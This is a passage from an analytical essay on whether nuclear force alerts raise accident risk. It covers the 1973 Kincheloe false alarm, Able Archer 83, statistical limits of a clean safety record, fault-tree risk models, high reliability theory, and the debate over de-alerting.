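Each plan had probably seemed reasonable to the staff who wrote it, and the conflict appeared only when SAC carried them all out together. SAC responded in December by reducing the requirement to six generals and assigning the duty to specific posts. High reliability theorists could fairly cite this as an example of an organization correcting itself after a near miss.

#### The false alarm at Kincheloe

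The best-known mishap of the alert happened at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan. SAC's chronology confirms it and puts it at 4:48 p.m. Washington time on 25 October. The klaxon sounded in the building where bomber crews were waiting on alert. They went to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post called them back. Workmen had accidentally set off the alarm while working on another klaxon, at the base softball field.

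Someone could have made this mistake on any day, since SAC always had some armed bombers on ground alert. The alert therefore enlarged an old pathway, as it did with a false start by the fighters stationed at Duluth. More bombers were ready to respond, and their crews had more reason to think the alarm was real. If the bombers had taken off, they would still have needed a second message before going on to their targets. Phillips worries most that Soviet intelligence, which was already watching American forces move, might have read a sudden launch as the start of an attack.

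#### What the crews and the Kremlin believed

Officials in Washington meant the alert as a warning, but the people who carried it out did not know that. That night, in his launch bunker in Montana, Blair thought about a sudden Soviet attack. He and his fellow officer reviewed how to make oxygen with hand-cranked canisters and how to dig to the surface afterwards. They did not know that the president was asleep. A false launch order or false attack warning would have reached men who already half expected one.

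Blair also writes that Soviet forces were going on high alert at the time. This is true of seven airborne divisions, which Moorer cited as evidence that the Soviets might intervene, but it doesn't seem to be true of Soviet forces in general. According to the Department of Defense, the Soviets detected the American alert immediately, and some members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted to mobilize in response. Brezhnev refused, saying of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

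So the mutually reinforcing alert that Bracken feared did not happen, even though one side had raised its readiness and the other had seen it. That counts against any claim that such a spiral is automatic. But Brezhnev personally decided not to respond with an alert, against the advice of some colleagues and partly to avoid ruining relations with Washington. Another leader might have decided differently. SAC's forces returned to normal on the afternoon of 26 October, after about a day and a half.

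#### A smaller alert in Korea

In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree in the demilitarized zone. US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3. Unlike the 1973 alert, this one supported a specific military operation, a return to finish the work on the tree. According to Smithsonian magazine, air defence missile units switched to ground targets, and fighters flew in from Florida to use a guided bomb that was not yet officially in service. No accident appears in the account, but as in 1962, the alert gave units unfamiliar jobs and brought in a weapon before it was ready for general use.

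### November 1983: the alert that did not happen

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. American signals intelligence found that a Soviet air army had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US Air Forces in Europe, chose not to recommend raising the readiness of American forces in response.

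Perroots returned to the subject in a letter in January 1989, shortly before he retired. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) quotes him asking what might have happened "if we had begun a precautionary generation of forces". His letter led to an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. In 1990 the board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and it praised Perroots for avoiding escalation.

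Historians disagree about how serious the danger was. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) cites records indicating that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a Western first strike. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used records from the Soviet Union's former allies to argue that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, and that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and understood that it was an exercise.

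Some of this evidence can be true together. An air army can load weapons as a precaution even if its leaders think an attack is unlikely, and signals intelligence can detect the loading but not the reason for it. Leaders can also fear a first strike in general without believing that one will come that week. The evidence for the preparations is therefore stronger than the evidence that war was near.

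Perroots's question still matters if Miles is right. Soviet leaders who had correctly recognized an exercise would have had to reconsider if American bombers had begun loading real weapons during it. If they were already frightened, the loading would have seemed to confirm their fears. In both cases the most dangerous pathway required an American alert, which Perroots's decision prevented. But nobody can show how the Soviet Union would have reacted, so this is a plausible pathway and not a near miss like the one in Alaska in 1962.

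### Russia's order of February 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty". The phrase didn't match any publicly known Russian readiness level. The next day Russia's defence ministry announced that the command posts of its missile forces, long-range bombers and two of its fleets had begun working with extra staff. American officials said they had seen no significant change in the position or readiness of Russian nuclear weapons.

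If those statements were accurate and complete, the order was a very mild alert. Adding staff to command posts moves no weapons and suspends no known safeguards, and may help people catch mistakes. But there is no public record of what the units did, what else the order contained or whether there were any mishaps. Burr and Kimball warned soon afterwards that if Putin had really raised the alert level, he had also accepted the dangers of accident and miscalculation that come with it.

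### Missing records

The American record is fuller, but it also has gaps. Burr (2009) reports that the Air Force refused that year to acknowledge that the 1973 DEFCON 3 alert had happened. It claimed that disclosure would cause "serious damage to the national security", although newspapers had explained the alert within days. In 2025, the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's account, from a published official history.

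Far less evidence is available from the Soviet Union, Russia and China. China would be a useful comparison for October 1969, when its leaders had reason to fear a Soviet strike on their nuclear facilities, but historians have no account of its nuclear forces that month to compare with SAC's chronologies. Phillips assumes that the Soviets had as many mishaps as the Americans. He may be right about the number, but the kinds of accident would have differed, since Soviet bombers apparently never flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard.

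## How strong is the evidence, and what do critics answer?

No nuclear alert has ended in an accidental nuclear explosion or a war. Anyone who thinks alerts are dangerous has to account for this record, and the airborne alert of 1962 looks like the most impressive part of it. In a month, SAC's B-52s flew more than 40,000 hours with hydrogen bombs aboard, and none crashed. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's history of the SAC alert force, President Kennedy gave General Power a plaque that December for SAC's "perfect record in flight safety" during the alert.

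### How much risk a clean record can rule out

The plaque covered only the bombers. Koser's *Strategic Air Command Casualties in the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes two fatal crashes of SAC reconnaissance jets during the same alert. On 26 October three RB-47s set out to find a Soviet tanker heading for Cuba, and one crashed on take-off from Bermuda, killing its crew of four. On 11 November an engine failed on another RB-47 as it took off in Florida, and three men died. Time magazine put the Air Force's losses during the alert at 15 men, including six in the crash of a transport aircraft at Guantanamo and the U-2 pilot shot down over Cuba. Time counted four dead in Florida, where Koser names three. These aircraft were flying because of the crisis, though they were not bombers on airborne alert.

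The bombers' own record also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose that each of the 2,088 flights had the same chance $p$ of a crash, whatever happened to the others. The chance of no crash at all is then $(1-p)^{2088}$. The largest $p$ that the record leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/2088}\approx 0.0014,$$

or about 1 crash in 700 flights. SAC's three best-known crashes in the 1960s suggest an everyday rate of about 1 in 10,000. So the flights of 1962 could have been some fourteen times as dangerous as usual, and a month without a crash would still not have been surprising enough to show it.

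The SAC history is also a poor guide to that everyday rate. It claims that alert operations ran "without incident" until the collision over Palomares in January 1966, although two hydrogen bombs had fallen on North Carolina in 1961. The historians are very unlikely to have omitted the 1961 crash because they considered it a training flight, since they also describe the Palomares bomber as on a training mission.

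For whole alerts, the numbers are far smaller. Four worldwide alerts, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001, ended without catastrophe. The same formula gives

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.53.$$

The record therefore rules out only a risk above about 53 percent per alert. If the true risk were 10 percent, which no government would knowingly accept, the chance of four clean alerts would still be about 66 percent.

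| Alerts without catastrophe | Highest risk per alert still possible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 4 | 53 percent |
| 16 (adding a dozen smaller alerts) | 17 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

The calculation assumes that the alerts were independent trials with the same risk, but they were not. US forces spent 30 days at DEFCON 3 or 2 in 1962, but the 1973 alert lasted a day and a half, and the one in 2001 was a response to terrorists. Barrett and colleagues think the 1973 alert arguably posed less danger of inadvertent war than the Cuban crisis, though more than ordinary peacetime. If only 1962 was a real test, the first row of the table applies, and we can learn almost nothing about the risk from the record. The alerts also shared equipment, plans and habits. A hidden flaw common to all of them might have needed one unlucky trigger that never came, in which case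 four successes are little better evidence of safety than one. On the other hand, SAC changed its procedures between alerts, so estimates based on the early ones may overstate the later risk.

Another problem with counting wars is that if one of these alerts had ended in a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count them. People who can count will therefore tend to find that no such war happened, whatever the risk was.

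None of this shows that the risk was high. The 53 percent figure is the highest risk that the record cannot rule out, and the true risk may have been one in a million. Critics are right that no alert has ever led to catastrophe, but there have been too few alerts for that to be strong evidence that the risk is low.

### A model built from smaller failures

False alarms are much more common than catastrophes, so they provide better data. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used them to estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a mistaken warning. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

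The tree has separate branches for calm and crisis. In calm periods, a false alarm must show up on both satellites and radars before it can reach the president as a serious warning. In a crisis, either is enough. An alarm that nobody has explained in the available time can also go to the president. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD worried that saboteurs might be behind an unexplained sensor failure, so in a crisis it was prepared to treat the failure itself as a sign of attack, which it would not have done in peacetime.

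| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6 percent a year, most likely 2 | One crisis in 50 years, or at most three |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | October and November 1962 |
| Conferences about a possible threat | 43 to 255 a year | US figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | The same figures |
| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
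| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false warning, in calm | Any value, with low ones likelier; average one third | One case, a Norwegian research rocket that Russia detected in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Any value from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely | No cases |

Time matters a great deal in the crisis branch. If explaining an alarm takes $y$ minutes on average and leaders have $w$ minutes to decide, the model puts the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline at

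$$e^{-w/y}.$$

If an alarm takes an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve and leaders have about 20 minutes to decide on an apparent attack by land-based missiles, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved when they must decide is 0.3 percent. American leaders would have about 3 minutes if the missiles seemed to come from a nearby submarine, and the chance rises to 40 percent. The model gives Russian leaders effectively no time in the submarine case, so nearly every such alarm would still be unresolved.

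Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. If leaders might launch by mistake in calm periods as well as in crises, the chance averaged 2 percent per year, with a median of 0.9 percent. Nine results in ten fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders might do so only in a crisis, the average was 1 percent and the median 0.3 percent, with a 5,000-fold range from 0.001 to 5 percent.

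So about half of the risk in the first version comes from crises, although its inputs imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis per year, based on a 2.7 percent annual chance of a crisis lasting about three weeks. Dividing the 1 percent risk from crises by the 2.7 percent chance of a crisis gives nearly 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis. That figure is alarming, but much of it results from a lack of data. Because there are no past cases to base an estimate on, the model treats every probability of a launch decision as equally likely, which makes the average one half.

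The results also fit the historical record, but this is weak evidence for them. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch, from 1975 to 2012, rule out only a yearly risk above 8 percent. They think some of their inputs are too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail, so they advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on specific values.

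The model's main weakness as evidence about alerts is that it assumes what Sagan set out to show. It finds crises more dangerous because its designers assumed that a warning is more likely to lead to a launch during a crisis. They based this assumption on accounts of NORAD's rules, but the calculation does not confirm those accounts. The model also leaves out bombers, loading accidents and armed fighters, and it has no separate input for the alert level. It gives a plausible estimate of the risk from one type of accident during a crisis, but it cannot show how much of that risk a government would avoid by keeping its forces at ordinary readiness.

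### The catch-22 of close calls

Sagan's evidence is mostly incidents that somebody or something stopped. A critic can treat each one as proof that the safeguards worked, while Sagan can treat it as proof that they nearly failed. He called this the catch-22 of close calls. Collecting more incidents doesn't help, because each side can count them as support. Leveson and colleagues, who admire Sagan's collection, note that readers can take it as evidence of luck or of a robust and well-defended system.

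Arithmetic can partly settle whether a near-accident is evidence of safety or of danger. Suppose two forces each have four independent safeguards, and each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 in the strong force and 1 time in 10 in the weak force. An error gets past three safeguards and the fourth stops it. The three failures are $10^3$, or 1,000, times more likely in the weak force, while the fourth safeguard's success is only $0.99/0.9=1.1$ times more likely in the strong force. The whole incident is therefore about 900 times more likely in the weak force. On this reasoning, a near-accident that used up most of the protection is evidence of weak safeguards, even though it ended well.

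The critic's best answer is to ask how many errors there were in total. The strong force would produce four such incidents in about 4 million errors, and the weak force would produce four in about 4,400. Someone who finds four incidents in an archive cannot tell which force produced them unless they also know how many errors the force handled without trouble.

How each incident ended also matters. In Alaska in 1962, no safeguard kept the American and Soviet fighters apart. They did not meet partly because some of the Soviet pilots had left to find fuel. The radar operators at Moorestown learned that their missile warning was false when no explosion followed. At Kincheloe in 1973, by contrast, the command post recalled the bomber crews as it was supposed to, and at Malmstrom the crews found the faults in their missiles and took them off alert. Those two cases support the critics. The Volk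 Field case, in which a car stopped the fighters, is harder to classify. Sagan counts an improvised rescue as luck, but high reliability theorists expect people on the spot to improvise when the rules don't cover a situation, and regard this as a strength.

Tamuz, in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, cites Sagan for the point that redundant layers of protection can hide signals of danger. If a second check always catches what the first one misses, the first can deteriorate for years without anyone noticing. People would then discover the problem only when an alert suspended the second check.

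The catch-22 also affects the mathematical model. Barrett and colleagues count every threat assessment conference that went no further as evidence that the next one will probably go no further either, which is the optimistic reading. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell less than proportionally, because the model then had less evidence that conferences end safely. Someone who favors the pessimistic reading would want to count some of those conferences as evidence that the next one is more likely to go further.

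### The dispute with high reliability theory

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* held a symposium on Sagan's book in 1994, with papers by La Porte (one alone and one with Rochlin), Perrow, and Sagan. Mascini (1998), in *Risky Information*, summarizes it as a rigorous debate over whether Sagan had stated high reliability theory correctly. La Porte complained of being misrepresented in the title of his paper, "A Strawman Speaks Up". He and his colleagues denied claiming that any organization could make itself safe by copying the practices they had seen.

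If La Porte was right, Sagan's incidents refute a stronger theory than anyone at Berkeley held. But the modest version of high reliability theory is less useful as an objection. It describes organizations that did well, which doesn't mean that a nuclear force will do well on alert. To reassure anyone about alerts, the theorists need the stronger claim, or at least evidence that those organizations' habits keep working when readiness rises.

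Their evidence on that point is thin. According to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the Berkeley researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the main aim was to launch and land aircraft safely, and captains could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. In war, speed and the mission compete with safety. Dulac and colleagues cite the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, as an example of what combat stress can do. They looked for statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war but found none. An alert resembles the wartime case because it puts readiness ahead of goals that normally come first.

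Dulac and colleagues also question whether the model organizations were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them. If this looser coupling is why air traffic control is safe, its safety record supports Perrow's argument.

Even the label "highly reliable" is difficult to apply, because it depends on what counts as a catastrophic failure. Roberts proposed using it for organizations that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. SAC flew an estimated 30,000 airborne alert flights between the crashes at Goldsboro and Thule, so it passes this test if failure means a nuclear explosion, but it had at least three failures if dropping a hydrogen bomb in a crash counts.

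Armed forces do have advantages that the theory would predict. Teaching slides on Sagan's book from the Brazilian university UNESP list isolation from society, intense training and discipline, although Perrow, according to the slides, doubted that the military model applied. SAC also learned from experience. It fixed its shortage of generals within weeks of the 1973 alert, and in July 1979 it held an exercise called Global Shield, which became a regular event. The exercise prepared hundreds of bombers, tankers and missiles at once and went through every phase of the nuclear war plan short of war. This is the best reply to the complaint that nobody tests the parts of an alert together, and it weakens the case for some accident routes after 1979. But rehearsals cannot include a frightened adversary, and SAC never had another worldwide alert that could test what it had learned.

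### Can the theory be wrong?

Other critics think normal accident theory is too vague to test. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it covers only a very small class of accidents, defines its concepts badly and offers little to policymakers. He also argues that attempts to widen the theory with ideas about interest groups and power replace it with something else. That criticism applies to Sagan's version, which relies on the interests of military organizations for much of its explanation.

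Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, find two reasons the theory is hard to disprove. However long a system has run safely, a believer can say that the accident is still to come. And because the analyst decides where the system begins and ends, the same event can be a normal accident under one definition but not under another. They conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, but they recommend teaching it because designers keep ignoring the danger it describes.

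In a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues, Perrow admits that he may have judged how complex and coupled some industries were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the accident rates cannot confirm his chart. Leveson and colleagues add that the chart predicts accidents badly. Nuclear weapons, near its dangerous corner, had never detonated by accident in more than 60 years, while oil refineries and chemical plants, which fall under manufacturing in its safest quarter, have many accidents. Leveson and colleagues would measure each design separately and distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling in time and coupling through shared information.

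These are serious objections to Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, but the claim about alerts could hold even if his is wrong. A historian can apply the removal test to the records of an incident, and the incident can fail. If documents showed that the Alaskan fighters also carried nuclear missiles in quiet months, the strongest case from 1962 would fail the test. The kinds of coupling that Leveson and colleagues want to measure are also easier to observe in an alert than across whole industries, because the same force can be compared before and after. One could record the minutes between a warning and the start of the engines, or the number of checks an order goes through, on the day before the alert and the day after.

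Silvast and Kelman's second point still has some merit. Moorestown counts as a new pathway if the step is described as "a radar watches Cuba with a test tape running", and as an old one if it is described as "an operator confuses a test with an attack". Reasonable people can disagree about which description is right, which is one reason the count for 1962 ranges from two to five new pathways.

### No count from quiet months

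Sagan searched the records of nuclear alerts for mishaps, but nobody has published an equally careful search of the same units in an ordinary month. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much an alert increases the rate of accidents, because strange failures happen in quiet months too. Barrett and colleagues mention two that happened outside a nuclear crisis: in 2007 a US bomber flew with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles by mistake, and in October 2010 launch crews lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles for 45 minutes.

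Even a careful comparison might not settle the matter. If researchers found six mishaps in the month of the Cuban alert and three in a quiet month, the difference could be due to chance. Were the two months equally dangerous, there would still be about a 25 percent chance that at least six of the nine mishaps fell in the alert month. Six against none would be more convincing, since the chance of that would be only 1 in 64 on the same assumption. The comparison would also have to account for the level of activity. An alert with six times as many bombers in the air could have more navigation errors in total even if each flight were safer than usual.

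The records are biased in the other direction. Mascini analysed 208 reports of accidents and near-accidents that employees of a large factory wrote between 1990 and 1995. The reporters judged people from other departments more harshly than those they worked with closely, and were more inclined to avoid assigning blame for a near-accident when a close colleague was responsible. He thought this supported Perrow's side, because a factory cannot learn properly from reports that protect the people in them. A bomber wing writing up its own alert has the same motive, and the U-2 unit acted on it when it recorded the flight over Siberia as a complete success. Historians have probably missed some mishaps of 1962 for this reason, but they have probably missed some in quiet months too, so the bias does not show which kind of month was worse.

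The missing comparison with quiet periods is a much bigger problem for the claim that alerts raise existing risks than for the claim that they create new ones. One well-documented case is enough to show that a new route exists. Even if a quiet month had fifty mishaps, the fighters in Alaska would still have carried nuclear missiles because of the alert. But a policymaker who wants to know whether the danger of alerts outweighs the benefit needs mishap rates, which Sagan's method does not produce.

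### Better counts from the Navy

The US Navy's 2017 collisions are an example of fuller evidence. On 17 June the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On 21 August the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both ships were based in Japan, where demand for patrols was high.

The GAO had already warned about these ships in May 2015. Their schedules had no periods set aside for training, unlike those of ships based in the United States, and about 7 percent of the crews' certifications had expired. The Navy kept sending the ships out as more of these certifications, which were meant to show that the ships were ready, expired. In September 2017 the GAO told Congress that 37 percent had expired by that June. Some of the expired certifications were for seamanship, and more than two thirds were at least five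 months out of date.

According to the Navy's own report on the *McCain*, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and manage the engines at once, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. In making the change, the crew unintentionally moved the steering to the second sailor's station too. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the ship turned across the tanker's path before anyone understood what had happened. Several of the sailors at the controls were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a different steering system, and the Navy had not trained them properly on the *McCain*'s. These conditions resemble the unfamiliar jobs and hurried arrangements of a nuclear alert, although the pressure in the Pacific had built up over years.

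The GAO's figures avoid the worst problem with Sagan's cases. The auditors counted certifications across all the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, including ships that had no collision, and could compare the results with an earlier count. They had also identified the danger two years before the collisions, so that finding did not depend on hindsight. The figures are good evidence that operational demand can erode a safeguard, but weaker evidence that the expired certifications caused the collisions, since most ships with expired certifications did not collide. They also support the weak version of the claim more than the strong one, because a poorly trained crew can lose control of a ship at any level of demand.

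## Can readiness be raised without the added danger?

If moving from peacetime to alert is itself dangerous, a good remedy should make that move smaller, rarer or better rehearsed. Governments have tried all three, and have also built safeguards into the weapons, where a hurried commander cannot easily remove them.

### Locks and safer warheads

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without entering the right code, which the people guarding it do not normally hold. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

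Other devices protect against accidents. In a modern American warhead, a switch called a strong link blocks the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a fire or short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Weak links are parts that a detonation needs but that fail in a fire before the strong link can. Many warheads also contain an explosive that is hard to set off by heat or impact. Since 1968, US designers have had to keep the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident below one in a million.

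Earlier bombs had less protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* quotes Robert McNamara as saying that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion in the 1961 crash in North Carolina.

Locks and safe designs work the same way at every alert level, and they help even against accidents that nobody foresaw. If a lock stops all but 1 in 1,000 unauthorized attempts to arm a weapon, it makes unauthorized use 1,000 times less likely, whether the attempt arises in peacetime or only because of an alert. In Alaska in 1962, a lock could have kept Lieutenant Schmutz from firing his nuclear missile. But an interceptor pilot may have only minutes to act, so commanders would have been tempted to release the code before take-off, which would have removed the lock's protection.

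A lock also cannot stop a valid order given by mistake. A president who orders a launch because of a false warning will send the correct code, and the warhead will work as designed. Locks and safer warheads therefore do not loosen the tight coupling between warnings and weapons or change how an adversary responds to an alert. Untested arrangements and contact between unfamiliar units can still cause mishaps, though a nuclear explosion is less likely to follow. Of the five mechanisms, locks and safer warheads help most with the removal of checks, because a lock is a check that stays in place unless someone hands out the code.

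### Taking bombers off alert

The end of the airborne alert in 1968 removed the everyday danger that a plane carrying hydrogen bombs would crash. By then, new radars could give at least 15 minutes of warning, so SAC could keep its armed bombers beside the runway and still hope to get them away in time. But the change also made any later airborne alert a bigger departure from routine, as Nixon's was in October 1969.

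President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off ground alert as well in September 1991. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) recounts that he acted on the advice of General George Lee Butler, SAC's last commander. Crews unloaded the bombs and put them in storage. Bush also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles and for the missiles on ten submarines, all of which were due for elimination under a treaty. These steps took only a few days. A week later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, and promised to keep his bombers at low readiness.

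In 1991 Bush also removed short-range nuclear weapons from US ships. Two years earlier General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had warned that reloading such weapons in a crisis could send an "exaggerated signal". *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012) points out that Powell carried out the removal anyway, and lists similar steps by other forces. NATO lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable fighters from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. From 1998 Britain kept its patrolling missile submarine at several days' notice to fire.

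None of these steps set off a race back to alert, which Kristensen and McKinzie count as evidence against the critics. This evidence is fairly weak, because Washington and Moscow had no nuclear crisis in the 1990s that would have tempted either to reverse the steps. The removal from ships has lasted best because the Navy later retired nearly all the weapons. Scrapped warheads can't be returned to ships in a crisis, so that transition has almost disappeared.

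### The case for longer launch times

Most proposals for *de-alerting* would extend the same idea to missiles. Kristensen and McKinzie quote estimates of how little time the present system allows, from a group that included General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, SAC's successor. By the group's estimates, warning teams may have three minutes to judge whether an attack is real, and commanders may have thirty seconds to brief the president, who then has at most twelve minutes to decide. After the order, missile crews need two minutes to launch and submarine crews need twelve. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, staff at US warning centres reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data in two past false alarms, and lost their posts because of the delay.

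Blair and colleagues' main example is the research rocket launched from Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crews. As the rocket's stages separated, the crews thought they might be seeing several missiles. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase, the first time a Russian leader had done so in an emergency. After about eight minutes, with only a few minutes left before the deadline for a response, officers established that the rocket was heading out to sea.

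If Russian missiles had needed a day to prepare, that deadline would not have existed. Even an hour would help. By Barrett and colleagues' formula, if alarms take 3.5 minutes to explain on average, the chance that one is still unexplained after 12 minutes is

$$e^{-12/3.5}\approx 0.03,$$

or about 3 percent. After an hour it falls to about 4 in 100 million. The second figure is too good to believe, because the formula assumes that people will explain every alarm eventually, and some faults would puzzle them for days. But an officer who cannot explain an alarm after an hour can at least see whether any warheads have landed.

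Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, describes several ways to lengthen launch times. They would create very different amounts of work in a crisis.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Work needed to restore the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Remove rapid-launch plans and stored targets | Hours for the targets, many days for the procedures | Staff reload targets and restore old procedures |
| Turn on safety switches in missile silos and leave launch devices off submarine tubes | About a day | Technicians visit the silos, and submarine crews fit the devices |
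| Keep warheads in silos and tubes next to their missiles | Days to weeks | Crews move and attach hundreds of warheads |
| Move warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | Convoys carry warheads back to the forces |

The safety switches come closest to a small, rehearsed transition. They add a day's delay, and technicians would repeat one simple task at each silo without handling a warhead. Depots give leaders the most time to think but require the most unfamiliar work afterwards. Blair recognized that a few warheads secretly returned to service could threaten a whole stockpile held in a handful of depots, so he wanted strict inspection and an agreed procedure for any return to alert.

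### Would both sides race back?

Officials who oppose de-alerting worry about what could happen when weapons are put back on alert. In 1998 the British government rejected keeping its submarines in port, because sending one to sea in a crisis might look like escalation. The Pentagon's Ted Warner told Congress in 1999 that steps to restore the alert "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". The Obama administration concluded in 2010 that an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready again.

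In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the Sandia weapons laboratory, Karas (2001) took the risks of high alert seriously but could not find a de-alerting measure that convincingly met his criteria. A measure had to be affordable and verifiable, leave the forces able to survive an attack, let both sides return to alert equally fast, and not disrupt arms control talks. He also thought that accidental war was most likely to follow a false warning during a crisis, and that a crisis might well make governments put their weapons back on alert. If so, de-alerting would protect people mainly in calm periods, when leaders are already inclined to doubt a warning, and the protection would be gone in a crisis.

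Blair replied that the race to re-alert already exists. He wrote that present forces are "prone to break-neck re-alerting during a crisis". Kristensen and McKinzie's estimates for 2012 support him. The United States had 921 of its 2,694 strategic warheads on alert, and Russia had 893 of its 2,547. About two thirds of each arsenal was not on alert, and both sides planned to ready many of these warheads in a crisis. Submarines would leave port, Russian mobile missiles would disperse into forests, and American crews would load bombers. The other side could see much of this and might do the same.

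So the present arrangement also carries the danger critics describe. But Blair's reply does not rule out that a race from zero would be worse. Today each side starts with roughly 900 warheads ready to fire, so readying the rest a day later than the other side matters little. If neither side had any ready, the first to ready its warheads would have a brief advantage.

Kristensen and McKinzie examine that advantage with two imaginary countries. Each has ten missiles in silos with ten warheads apiece. One country can fire two missiles, aim two warheads at every enemy silo, and keep 80 warheads in reserve. Even if each silo has a 95 percent chance of destruction, the chance that at least one missile survives is

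$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

One missile could destroy ten cities, so they consider the risk of striking first unacceptable.

A leader who could simply choose peace would surely agree, but one who expects an attack is comparing two disasters. Striking first leaves the enemy with an average of half a missile, or 5 warheads, while being struck first leaves it with 80. If each side would fire its remaining warheads at cities, striking first would reduce the expected number landing at home once the chance of an enemy attack passed $5/80$, or about 6 percent. In a frightening crisis, a leader could easily believe the chance was that high.

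The imaginary forces are deliberately badly designed. If the ten missiles on each side carried one warhead apiece, an attacker who fired all ten, two at each silo, would destroy fewer than five silos on average and have nothing left. The stronger part of Kristensen and McKinzie's answer is that governments can choose forces that gain little from striking first, and then de-alert those. They also calculate that if the real forces of 2012 had all been off alert, about 37 Russian and 88 American silo-based warheads would have survived a surprise attack. Thirty-seven Russian warheads on American cities could have caused more than 115 million casualties.

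To avoid the race, the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to remove rapid launch from its war plans, so that it would have no reason to put its land-based missiles back on alert in a crisis. That would make the transition less frequent, but wouldn't make it safer when it did happen. The proposal also depends on a president keeping to the policy under pressure, while military advisers warn that the missiles might be lost.

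### The case for missiles that are always ready

In War on the Rocks' *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, Mel Deaile and Al Mauroni of the US Air Force Center for Unconventional Weapons Studies defend constant readiness. When they wrote, the United States had 450 missile silos and 45 launch control centres, and they estimated that an enemy would need more than 500 warheads to destroy them. If the missiles were off alert and the submarines carried no warheads, an enemy could cripple the American force by hitting three bomber bases and two submarine bases. They argue that relying on submarines alone would mean betting that nobody ever learns to find them.

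They also reject the phrase "hair-trigger". Two people must take part in every launch, only the president can order one, and a president who doubts a warning can wait. But Butler, who had run the system, said its planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived.

The history of alerts adds an argument for constant readiness. A missile that is always ready needs no hurried work in a crisis, so crews have no reason to repeat the improvised handover at Malmstrom in 1962. General Stephen Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, told the Senate that the Minuteman force was on alert around the clock, with 98 percent of it able to carry out its mission. Constant readiness makes the transition to alert smaller, but it does so by keeping the short deadline of an alert in force every day of the year,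 as SAC once did with its airborne bombers.

In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), Paul Davis, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, suggests a compromise that would allow launch before enemy warheads land only under extreme alert, and would let the president delegate launch authority in advance only under high or extreme alert. This would make ordinary days safer, but going on alert would then shorten the time to decide and let more people order a launch during the same few hours when crews were loading weapons. Of the proposals here, his would add the most changes to the transition to alert.

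### India and Pakistan

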